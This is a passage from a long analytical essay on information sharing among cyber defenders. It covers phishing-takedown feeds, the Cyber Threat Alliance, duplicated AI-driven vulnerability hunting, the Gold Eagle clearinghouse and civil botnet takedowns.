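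These companies thought they removed sites within a few hours, but Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found that the average site lasted for days. Clayton explains why in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog. Companies that were sending their feeds to the researchers were not sending them to each other. If company A had a contract to protect a bank but only company B knew of a site imitating the bank, neither acted, because A didn't know the site existed and nobody was paying B to remove it.

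For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) combined six months of phishing feeds from several sources, including two takedown companies, and monitored every site to see when it disappeared. Compared with sites the contracted company knew about from the start, those it learned of late lasted about two days longer on average, and those it never learned of lasted about five days longer. Moore and Clayton estimated that the failure to share put an extra $326 million a year at risk, counting only the two companies' clients.

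Moore (2008), in *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks*, gives a detailed breakdown for a shorter period, October to December 2007.

| | Company A's clients | Company B's clients |
|---|---|---|
| Banks attacked | 53 | 66 |
| Phishing sites | 7,106 | 2,178 |
| Sites the company never learned of | 2,219 (31%) | 115 (5%) |
| Sites the company learned of after others | 2,225 (31%) | 80 (4%) |
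| Average lifetime if only the company knew | 13 hours | 16 hours |
| Average lifetime if the company never knew | 112 hours | 43 hours |
| Average lifetime if the company learned late | 51 hours | 31 hours |

Company A removed sites very quickly when it knew about them. Half of the sites known only to company A were already gone when the researchers first checked them. But it didn't know about nearly a third of the sites it was supposed to remove. One in eight of those lasted more than a week, compared with about one in thirty of the sites it knew about.

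The most frequently attacked banks had the most to gain from sharing. For company A's clients targeted by fewer than ten phishing sites in the period, about three-quarters of the sites appeared only in company A's feed, probably because the banks themselves had reported them. For clients targeted by more than a thousand, the share was about 30 per cent. Company B's feed was more complete, but its job was also easier because its clients were mostly smaller banks and credit unions.

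Sites that the contracted company never discovered still disappeared eventually. Moore suggests that hosting companies noticed some and volunteers reported others. The measured delay would therefore have been longer without help from other defenders.

The figure for sites that a company learned of late is less certain. A site has to survive for some time before anyone can discover it late, so this group will contain more of the sites that are hard to remove. Moore acknowledges this kind of bias, and his data show roughly how large it is. Sites that company A found first and others found later lasted 39 hours on average, three times as long as those only company A found, although company A knew about both from the start. Sites that others found first lasted 51 hours. The fairest comparison may therefore be between 51 and 39 hours, which suggests that learning late kept sites up longer by closer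 to half a day than two days. This bias doesn't affect the much larger gap for sites that company A never learned of.

The dollar figure is the weakest part of the study, which describes its own model as "rough and ready". In the model, a site catches 8.5 victims before anyone detects it and another 8.5 for each day it stays up, and each victim loses $572, an average from the research company Gartner. In the three-month data, a site company A never learned of stayed up about 98 hours longer than it should have, which the model converts to 35 extra victims and $20,000. The total is proportional to the number of victims, and in 2009 Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* gave a figure of 20 a day, more than twice as many. The same article put worldwide phishing losses at just under half a billion dollars a year. If that is right, two companies'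 failure to share information would account for about two-thirds of the world's losses, which seems too much. The comparison is inexact because the study estimates money at risk, not money lost, but the extra hours online are much better evidence than the dollar figure.

### Companies that waited to be paid

The takedown companies also held back effort. One gang, known as rock-phish, accounted for about half of all phishing. Each of its domains imitated up to 25 banks, so anyone who got a domain suspended protected all of those banks. Both companies tracked the gang's domains continuously but started removing them only when the gang was attacking their own clients.

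| Whose clients the gang was attacking | Days | Average lifetime of new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company's | 30 | 141 hours |
| Only company A's | 22 | 43 hours |
| Only company B's | 24 | 48 hours |
| Both companies' | 16 | 41 hours |

This is close to a natural experiment, because the gang presumably chose its targets for reasons that had little to do with these two companies. When either company had a reason to act, domains lasted about a third as long as when neither did. Having both act shortened that time very little further, which suggests that one competent defender with a motive was nearly as effective as two. Most of the days when neither company had a reason to act fell in December, so the Christmas holidays may explain some of the difference.

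Moore also warns that banks can free-ride. A bank attacked by the same gang can avoid paying a takedown company if somebody else's will remove the domain anyway.

### The companies' reply

The takedown companies accepted that sharing would speed up removals, but many did not want to share for free. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, replied on the researchers' blog that finding phishing sites takes heavy investment in staff and technology. If the best companies had to give the results to weaker competitors, he argued, they would move their money into other products, and banks would be left with the worst providers. An employee of PhishLabs, another takedown company, said that the companies often find phishing sites in spam supplied by internet providers, whose contracts forbid sharing the sites' addresses.

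Olson had a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a good one. It matches the prediction of Gordon and colleagues that firms spend less when they can use each other's work. The researchers' own figures also show why a company with a good feed would refuse to share it. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, estimated that over six months shared feeds would have reduced the money at risk by $163 million for company A's clients and by only $3.5 million for company B's. Company B would have given away its main selling point for little benefit to its clients.

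*How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, proposes a club in which companies that mostly receive information pay those that mostly supply it. Every company would send its raw feed to a trusted third party. The third party would record who found each site and when, and immediately pass the combined feed to all members. Each company would pick out the sites that imitated its own clients, and an auditor would later work out who had helped whom. Suppose company B found 100 sites imitating company A's clients that A had missed, and A found 200 imitating B's clients that B had missed. B would then pay A an agreed finder's fee for the difference of 100 sites.

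The fee addresses Olson's main objection, because a company with a better feed would earn more by sharing it. But it also creates new ways to cheat. A company could copy addresses from the shared feed and claim to have found them independently, so the researchers proposed planting fake addresses in the feed to catch it. Readers of the blog suggested that a company could also submit every address it saw in an email, hoping that some were phishing sites, or set up phishing sites against a competitor's clients and collect a fee for finding them.

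Another reader suggested releasing the feeds for free after a delay, as stock exchanges do with share prices. The researchers replied that phishing feeds lose their value too quickly for this to work, but the PhishLabs employee thought late information would still be better than none.

The researchers cited antivirus companies as proof that competitors can share. At first, these companies also kept their virus collections to themselves and advertised how complete they were. Magazines ran comparative tests, but the results depended on who had supplied the viruses, and the companies gradually began to exchange samples. By 2008 they had been sharing for more than fifteen years and considered it very bad manners to refuse someone a sample. They competed on price and support instead, and limited the exchange to established members that had shown they had something to contribute.

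The comparison only partly supports the researchers. A new virus threatens the customers of every antivirus company, so each company can use almost any sample its rivals have. A phishing site usually imitates one bank, so knowing about it helps only the company with that bank's contract. Sharing therefore benefits antivirus companies about equally, but it may benefit some takedown companies much more than others. But Moore points out that takedown companies have a few powerful customers. A few large banks could have made sharing a condition of their contracts, which millions of separate antivirus users could not do.

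They don't seem to have done so quickly. In 2009 Moore told Harvard Magazine that he had tried without success to persuade the companies, and that more than a third of the pages imitating their client banks were still unknown to the company responsible for removing them. Customers paid for an exclusive feed, so sharing made a company's product less attractive. Gal-Or and Ghose's model predicts that companies won't share in that case, although its prediction that close competition strongly encourages sharing would otherwise put takedown companies among the first to share.

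The researchers also checked whether long-lived phishing sites did any harm, since a site that criminals advertised for only a day might catch nobody in its second week. Testing this required data on when the criminals sent their spam, which the email security company Cisco IronPort supplied (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2009). *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (Moore, Clayton and Stern) found that criminals kept sending spam for some of the long-lived sites. Threatpost quoted the researchers as saying that this made them more confident in their estimate of the harm, which they then put at about $330 million a year.

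### How the Cyber Threat Alliance works

The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) began in 2014 as an informal arrangement between competing security companies, including Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec. It became a non-profit in 2017. Its members sell protection to other organisations, unlike most members of an ISAC, who are trying to protect themselves. A member that learns of a malicious domain can therefore block it for thousands of customers at once.

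The Cyber Threat Alliance differs from most sharing groups mainly in requiring its members to contribute. Neil Jenkins, then the alliance's chief analytic officer, described the system in CyberScoop's *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*. Members submit indicators in the STIX format to an automated platform. The alliance encourages them to add context, such as the attacker's techniques, described in the terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An algorithm scores each submission, giving more credit for timely information and for context. Members must regularly share a certain amount to get access to everything the others have shared.

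The alliance turns a public good into one that members must contribute information to receive. In the 50-member example, a member that stops contributing loses at least part of the benefit of the other 49 reports, so withholding is no longer the obvious choice. The alliance also avoids the bookkeeping in the phishing researchers' plan, which requires working out who owes whom a finder's fee. But this only works if the alliance is willing to cut off a member that contributes too little, even a large one whose information the others want.

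Unlike the federal government's automated programme, the platform labels each submission with the name of the company that made it. A company that submits poor information therefore damages its reputation among people it meets regularly. A security company reporting an attack on somebody else may welcome the credit, and has less to be embarrassed about than a bank that has been hacked. The alliance also discourages members from sharing details about victims.

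Jenkins reported some years ago that members were sharing more than 3.5 million indicators a month, which they could use to protect customers around the world within minutes. That is about 42 million a year, more than three times what the government's programme shared in its best year. The two organisations may count differently, and neither total measures whether anyone was safer. Jenkins had an interest in presenting the alliance as a success, and he did not compare its members' customers with anyone else's.

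Members also share finished research with each other before they publish it, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. When the research exposes a group of attackers, the other members add protections for their own customers before the report appears. By the time the attackers learn that they have been watched, much of what they were using may already be blocked. Members shared more than 215 reports and blog posts this way between May 2018 and the time Jenkins wrote, and the Cyber Threat Alliance still lists early warnings about research findings among the things it offers members.

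A company gives up little by sharing a report early, because it has finished the research and was about to publish the information anyway. The risk is that another member will publish first or alert the attackers. Jenkins wrote that members do neither and often help improve the report. The programme began to grow only once members knew each other personally. This fits the idea of secrecy as a weakest-link good, since a company will send its draft only if it trusts the least reliable recipient.

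Under both the quota and the early sharing programme, a member can still withhold its most valuable discovery, which matters in a hunt. It can meet the quota with routine indicators and then has no further reason to share. It may keep the discovery to sell it or to continue watching the adversary, and early sharing doesn't cover the discovery until the member decides to publish. Jenkins acknowledges that members don't share everything. A quota suits total-effort work such as blocking ordinary malware, where the sum of many contributions counts. In a best-shot task, every member can meet the quota without anyone sharing the one report they all need.

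### Does a quota reward quantity over quality?

Members are also tempted to fill any quota with as little work as possible. A security company's systems automatically record huge numbers of suspicious events, and submitting them unchecked takes much less work than finding out what they mean. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) argues that a member who submits unchecked events is also a kind of free-rider, even though it would look generous if judged by the number of its contributions.

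One proposal uses four measures of a contribution's quality. Correctness is whether the information is accurate. Relevance is whether other members care about that kind of threat. Utility is how much the details help someone recognise the attack. Uniqueness is whether the information adds anything to what others have already submitted. An assessor scores each contribution against a trusted reference collection, then combines the scores using weights that suit the group.

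To test this, the researchers used about 12,000 malware samples from 11 families, which antivirus companies had labelled on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products. They trained a classifier to recognise each family, using samples that analysts had checked by hand. They scored each company's correctness by whether its labels matched the classifier's predictions. For relevance, they gave 5 points for malware aimed at particular targets, 3 for trojans such as those that steal banking passwords, and 1 for common malware that floods websites with traffic. For utility, they gave 5 points for a recognised family name, 2 for a generic label such as "trojan", and 1 for a label such as "suspicious".

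The rankings by quality and by volume were very different. Three of the companies with very high volume scores had quality scores close to zero. Three others scored well on quality, but their volume scores were between 15 and 75 per cent lower. Most companies did much worse on correctness than on volume.

This is good evidence that a simple count can be a badly misleading measure of who is contributing. It is weaker evidence that quotas cause companies to submit rubbish, because these companies weren't trying to meet one. They were labelling files for their own products, and software that blocks a file protects the customer even if the label is only "suspicious". The label matters more in a hunt, where defenders need to know whether two attacks came from the same adversary. The researchers also chose the points, and a group mainly worried about websites going down would have ranked the companies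 differently.

The alliance's scoring partly meets the objection, since it rewards timeliness and context as well as submission. But an algorithm can check that a member has filled in the field for the attacker's technique much more easily than it can check that the answer is right. AI is likely to widen this difference, because an AI-assisted defender could attach a detailed and plausible account of the attacker to every routine event it records, and collect the credit for context without investigating anything. The label showing who submitted each account would help only if other members checked enough of them to notice the problem.

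Quality is hard to score when the adversary is new, because the assessor in Al-Ibrahim and colleagues' system needs reference examples of the same kind of threat, and none exist yet. The system could still reward such a report for being unique, but junk is often unique too, and uniqueness was the only measure the researchers didn't test, because they considered it trivial to assess. A group could instead score reports afterwards by how many members found the same attacker in their own records, much as the phishing researchers' auditor would have counted the sites each company had missed. A member with an important discovery would then have a reason to share it immediately, even if it had already met its quota for the week.

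## Duplicated work and the clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

Defenders who share everything they find can still waste much of their effort by searching the same places. Suppose ten defenders are looking for an adversary's server, and each has time to check a tenth of the places where it might be. If they divide the places among themselves, they check all of them. If each picks its tenth at random, together they check only 65 per cent. If they all think alike and pick the same tenth, they check 10 per cent.

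The 65 per cent comes from the same formula as the chance that at least one of several independent defenders spots an adversary. If each of *N* defenders checks a random share *s* of the places, together they cover

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ

of them. With ten defenders checking a tenth each, about 39 per cent of the places get one visit, 26 per cent get two or more, and 35 per cent get none. It would take 29 such defenders to cover 95 per cent of the places at random, while ten who divided the work would cover everything.

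Real defenders start with the places most likely to contain flaws rather than choosing at random. This is sensible for each defender individually, but it makes them more likely to duplicate each other's work.

### The cost of searching without talking

In *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015), Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh worked out how much a group loses if its members never communicate. They imagined an endless row of boxes, most promising first. An adversary hides a treasure in one of them, so the searchers have to plan for the worst case. Each searcher opens one box per step. A lone searcher should open the boxes in order, and will reach box 90 on the 90th step. Two searchers who split the odd and even boxes will reach it in 45 steps.

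If two searchers can't talk and both follow the lone searcher's plan, they open the same boxes at the same moment and the second adds nothing. To avoid this they have to choose partly at random, which means they sometimes open unpromising boxes too early and still sometimes repeat each other. The best plan for *k* searchers is for each to open two random boxes from the first *k* + 1, then two more from the first 2(*k* + 1), then two more from the first 3(*k* + 1), and so on, never opening the same box twice. This makes the group faster than a lone searcher by a factor of

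(*k*/4) × (1 + 1/*k*)².

Two searchers are 9/8 times as fast as one, so a search that would take one searcher 90 days takes two working together about 80. Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that no plan without communication can do better.

The loss is a little smaller if the treasure is placed at random rather than by an adversary. Korman and Rodeh (2016) showed in *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* that the best possible speed-up is then *k*(*k* + 1)/(3*k* − 1).

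| Searchers | Speed-up if they divide the boxes | Speed-up without communication, adversary hides the treasure | Speed-up without communication, treasure placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 13.0 | 17.1 |

A large group that can't communicate therefore loses about three-quarters of its potential speed against an adversary who hides well. Fraigniaud and colleagues argue that this loss may still be worth accepting, because dividing the work is fragile. If two searchers split the boxes and one drops out, nobody opens that searcher's half. A small difference between their lists can be just as bad. If the second searcher's list has one extra box near the start, every later box shifts by one place, and from then on both searchers open the same half of the boxes and neither opens the rest.

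These results assume that every searcher makes its own random choices. That may not hold when ten people give the same AI model the same instructions. If it doesn't, they would be closer to ten lone searchers all starting at the first box.

### When everyone runs the same tools

The best evidence of how much AI-assisted defenders' work overlaps comes from people who look for software flaws. They search code rather than pursue attackers, but many of them now use AI to search the same programs without consulting each other.

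People who find security bugs in the Linux kernel have traditionally reported them to a private mailing list. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, on how the number of reports has grown. About two years earlier, the list received two or three a week. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the whole increase was "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking reports with no real bug behind them. Since the start of 2026, the list has received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers. It also now receives duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

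In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were "finding the same things with the same tools". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, maintainers were spending their time forwarding messages to the right people or replying that the bug had already been fixed a week or a month before.

The kernel developers responded with a new rule, described in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Anyone who finds a bug with AI should treat it as public and report it directly to the maintainers of that code, not to the private list. The report has to be short and include a reproducer, a tested way of triggering the bug. The security team reasoned that these bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day",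 so they are not really secret. Torvalds added that a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see each other's reports.

Torvalds's point applies to any hunt in which defenders send their findings to a central body. The people who run a private list can see which reports overlap, but only after several searchers have done the same work. Searchers who can read the reports can check for overlap before they start, as deconfliction requires. Attackers can also read a public list, though people disagree about how much secrecy about flaws still protects anyone.

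Other projects report similar increases. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that monthly reports and enquiries to its security inbox had risen from about nine to roughly 70. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. Many of the senders can't answer the maintainers' follow-up questions. Akrites, an industry group that coordinates fixes for open-source software, describes a popular library receiving one flaw "described five different ways from five reporters in one week" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

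Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. On 1 February 2026 he stopped paying for reports of security flaws and took the project off HackerOne, a website that handles such reports, because AI had made it too easy to invent bugs. One report described a crash in a function that did not exist. The project was back on HackerOne a month later, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

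The invented bugs have since become a minor problem. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that the rate of slop was low but the reports kept coming, including duplicates from people who run the same tools. Most are well written and technically correct, but they often mistake an ordinary bug for a security flaw, because AI is good at finding bugs but poor at judging their security context. The reports rarely include a fix. Each takes the curl team hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

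Checking reports is therefore the expensive part. Stenberg's talk includes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to review. Contrast Security sells security tools and chose a striking case, but review would still be the larger expense even if the true ratio were far below 400 to 1. A duplicate costs the sender almost nothing and the maintainer bears nearly all of the cost, so the sender has little reason to check whether somebody else has already reported the bug. Recognising a duplicate should take less than half an hour, though perhaps not much less when five people have described the same flaw in different ways.

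Duplicate findings use up the time of the people who have to act on them. The overlap calculation leaves this out because it measures only how many places nobody searched.

### Three models with one flaw in common

In November 2026 the security vendor Echo published results that seem to contradict the maintainers. Its researchers gave three AI models the same code from three widely used open-source projects, and the same instructions and tools for finding flaws. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, flaws that no attacker could reach and behaviour the projects had documented as intended, which left 121 distinct candidates.

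| Models that found the candidate | Candidates |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Two | 20 |
| Only one | 100 (83%) |

No model led on all three projects. Mythos had the most findings that survived checking, but it cost $303 to run. GLM-5.3 cost $22 and found valid flaws that Mythos missed.

Torvalds and Stenberg were describing many people who use the same tools, whereas Echo compared different tools. Echo's three models made 143 valid findings, covering 121 candidates (100 found by one model, 20 by two and one by all three), so only 22 findings, or 15 per cent, repeated another model's work. If ten people ran each model, and every run of a model found the same flaws, the maintainers would receive 1,430 reports of the same 121 candidates, and 92 per cent would be duplicates. Real runs of one model will differ somewhat, so this exaggerates the share of duplicates. Mitchell's account doesn't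 show by how much, because it doesn't compare repeated runs of one model.

Popular software will also get some duplicate reports even if the searchers have nothing in common. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 flaws that AI can currently find, which is probably a low guess, and 200 people each report one at random in a month. Any two reports have a one in 1,000 chance of matching, but there are 19,900 pairs, so about 20 will match. That is nearly one per working day, which is roughly what Tarreau saw.

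With seven random reports a day, however, the kernel team would see duplicates arrive on the same day about once in seven weeks. The team says this happens often, so the searchers must be overlapping far more than chance would produce. They may have started using a new model in the same week, or asked similar questions about the same recently changed code.

Echo's checking also affects the comparison. The company removed repeats and false alarms before it counted, but maintainers have to read those too. Some of the disagreement between models was about what deserved a report. In one case GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the same behaviour but dismissed it as documented. After testing, Echo rated the issue low. The models rated 55 of the 121 candidates high or critical, and only 31 of those deserved such a rating. Any mistakes that remain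 among the 121 would make the models look more different than they are, since two models rarely make the same mistake.

Even so, the result is encouraging for defenders who use different models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* predicted that copies of one model would share blind spots, and Echo's test suggests that models from different companies share fewer of them. It also suggests that much remains to be found. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed by comparing the number they saw once with the number they saw twice. Applying a common version of this method to Echo's figures gives an estimate of at least 280 candidates in the three projects, so the three models together would have found fewer than half. This is a rough estimate from three small samples, but it means that an attacker with a fourth model might well find something the other three missed.

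A group of defenders would therefore gain more from assigning different models to different members than from adding more people who use the most popular model. But the group needs someone to assign the models and someone to notice when two reports describe the same flaw.

### Gold Eagle

The United States has given this job to a clearinghouse, a central body that receives findings from many defenders, removes duplicates and assigns the follow-up. President Donald Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists its three tasks: coordinating and deconflicting scans for software flaws, discovering and validating flaws, and coordinating repairs and the distribution of patches. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse. The White House announced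 the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

The plan addresses both kinds of waste. A senior official said the clearinghouse would "deconflict and make sure resources are not being wasted" on scanning for or fixing the same flaws (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Cybersecurity Dive described the goal as spreading the country's flaw hunters and their AI tools over the widest possible range of software. This would raise their coverage from the 65 per cent in the opening example, or lower, towards 100 per cent.

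The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with support from the Department of War (formerly Defense), the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) names banks among the most likely early participants, which may help explain the Treasury's role. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the part that receives reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at launch, the administration had not specified who would run it day to day.

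Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. The White House announcement (2026) mentions "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" but doesn't name any. Anthropic has said it will take part. Officials told CyberScoop that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws (*White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*).

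Suppose a bank scans an open-source library with an AI model and finds a flaw. If the process works as officials have described it, the bank sends the finding to Gold Eagle, a platform that collects AI-generated reports, checks whether each flaw is real and looks for earlier reports of it. Gold Eagle then passes selected findings to VINCE, an older website where the people who find a flaw, the software's makers and professional coordinators can discuss it privately. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988, has run VINCE since 2020. Engineers from government and industry help decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes, which then go to the companies and agencies that use the software.

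Only the AI-driven intake is new. K&L Gates considers the reliance on VINCE a strength because VINCE's procedures have a track record. People who find flaws in the traditional way are supposed to keep using VINCE directly, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

This arrangement was changing two months after the launch. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open its own new platform on 17 September 2026, and that anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use it after 17 November. The older portal stays open for reports to the Carnegie Mellon centre. A finder now has to know which organisation should receive a report before sending it, so two people who find the same flaw may well report it to different places.

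Gold Eagle's results so far are hard to judge. The White House said at launch that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws and was coordinating checks. By early September, CISA was describing it as a system that takes in, validates and deduplicates AI-generated reports. APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) shows that federal officials were urging public transport agencies to look at it. None of these accounts gives figures for how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates or how many flaws have been fixed as a result. The share of duplicates would be especially useful, and publishing it would reveal nothing to an attacker.

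### Will companies send their findings?

A clearinghouse can remove duplicates only from the reports it receives. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Keeper Security's security chief, Shane Barney, said companies may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw, particularly one with no fix yet, because it is unclear what protection they would get. A lawyer quoted in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) warned that sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

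Much of the protection comes from the 2015 information-sharing Act, which Congress has extended only for short periods. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official says that without the Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged". K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that the Act, even while in force, covers reports sent through a university's platform. The Software Engineering Institute must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the Department of War, and a company might not expect this when it reports a flaw to a programme led by the Treasury.

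Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists more questions that the announcement left open, including how Gold Eagle will choose which software to test, how long participants must keep a finding to themselves, and whether a software company may warn its own customers in the meantime. The choice of software matters most for duplication. If Gold Eagle only receives findings, it can reduce the time maintainers waste on duplicates, but searchers will already have duplicated each other's work. To prevent that, it has to tell participants, before they start, what others are scanning, and they have to be willing to announce their plans and follow its suggestions. Police forces have long used registries for a similar purpose.

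### Too many clearinghouses

Before Gold Eagle, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched Akrites in June 2026. Its founding participants include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and JPMorganChase. According to *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws* (Lagonsin, 2026), Akrites offers maintainers a single channel for reports of serious flaws and repairs critical software that has no active maintainer. The security company Chainguard started a similar system called Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorganChase and others. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell fixes through a service called Lightwell.

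Luta Security, a consultancy that advises organisations on handling reports of flaws, pointed out that Gold Eagle overlaps with all three, and that one more participant "isn't necessarily helping" if the goal was deconfliction. If two people find the same flaw and each reports it to one of four clearinghouses at random, they will pick different ones three-quarters of the time. Neither clearinghouse will then notice the duplicate unless the two compare their records.

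This may exaggerate the problem, because the memberships overlap heavily. Chainguard, IBM, Red Hat and Anthropic all belong to Akrites, and Anthropic also intends to join Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation has promised that Akrites will coordinate with government efforts, and CISA says that Gold Eagle will supplement private programmes, not replace them. But shared members alone don't remove duplicates. The clearinghouses would need a common list of flaws, or at least a way to ask each other, without describing a flaw in full, whether it is already known.

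The federal government may also be duplicating its own work. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups on AI security. CISA had no visible role in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

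CISA may be more involved than the announcements show, so its absence from them doesn't prove that the task force excluded it. If it has no role in the task force, two federal groups will be approaching the same companies about AI security, and only Gold Eagle will include CISA, which handles reports of flaws for the government.

### More reports than fixes

Even a single clearinghouse that everyone used might not speed up repairs much. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". He said that every security team he had worked with already had more repairs to make than it could complete, and that coordination doesn't provide more engineers to make them. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has over 1,600 entries,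 and federal agencies are missing its mandatory deadlines. Gunter Ollmann, now at the security company Cobalt, was more positive because he thought duplicate scanning wastes time that analysts could spend on repairs, but he agreed that finding flaws is no longer the hard part.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts likewise called the government's promises overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security doubts even this, because a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may need to patch in different orders. Both views can be right, because a central body can warn everyone that attackers are already using a flaw without knowing which machines a hospital can do without during repairs.

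Another approach is to make finders check their findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft started with thousands of unchecked AI findings about six open-source projects. After reviewing them, they privately sent the maintainers just 99 reports, about 16 per project. At half an hour each, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken the maintainers 1,000 hours to read, while 99 reports would take about 50. GitHub and Microsoft have the resources to do this checking, but an amateur with a rented AI model probably can't or won't do it.

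Finders also can't catch duplicates of other finders' reports by checking only their own. If five companies each ran a pilot like this one on the same project, the maintainers could receive five excellent reports of the same flaw. Defenders therefore need finders to remove their own false alarms and a shared list to remove duplicates across finders.

Neither would be enough to deal with the backlog that Anthropic's own project has revealed. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that AI has found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*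 (November 2026). Only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed.

Some of this gap is delay, since maintainers need time to write and test a fix, and the ledger may not record it immediately. VulnCheck's review was also a critical one. But duplication can't explain much of the gap, because a single organisation keeps the ledger and can remove repeats. Most of those 4,866 reports are probably waiting for someone with time to handle them, and dividing the search better would only make the queue longer.

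## Takedowns that damaged other defenders' work

A duplicate report of a software flaw gives the maintainer extra reading, but when two defenders act against the same botnet, one can destroy what the other has built. The best-known examples come from Microsoft, which has used the US civil courts against botnets since March 2010.

A company can't arrest anyone, but it can sue, which helps because a takedown depends on other companies, such as those that register domains or rent out servers. David Dittrich, who had given evidence for Microsoft in two earlier cases, pointed out in *Thoughts on the Microsoft's "Operation b71" (Zeus botnet civil legal action)* (2012) that these companies can turn down a request from a self-described victim of crime, but if they refuse a federal court's order, they may have to defend the refusal in that court.

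### How a civil takedown works

The company begins by studying the malware and listing the domains and network addresses that infected computers contact for instructions. The list doesn't show who owns those domains and addresses now. Malware often contains backup domains that the criminals haven't registered yet, and some malware generates new domains from a formula. Researchers register these domains themselves and use them as sinkholes, so a list taken straight from the malware is likely to include some of the researchers' domains.

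Next, the company files a sealed complaint against "John Does", because it doesn't know the criminals' names. It asks for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, which means the judge hears only one side. Shadowserver's *Has the sun set on the Necurs botnet* explains that the company can get such an order against unknown defendants if it can demonstrate damage. The secrecy stops the criminals from moving their servers before the order takes effect. But a researcher whose sinkhole is on the list doesn't hear about the case either, and nobody in the courtroom has a reason to mention the sinkhole. The company posts a cash bond in case it wrongly harms someone, but money helps a shop that loses sales more than a researcher who loses data.

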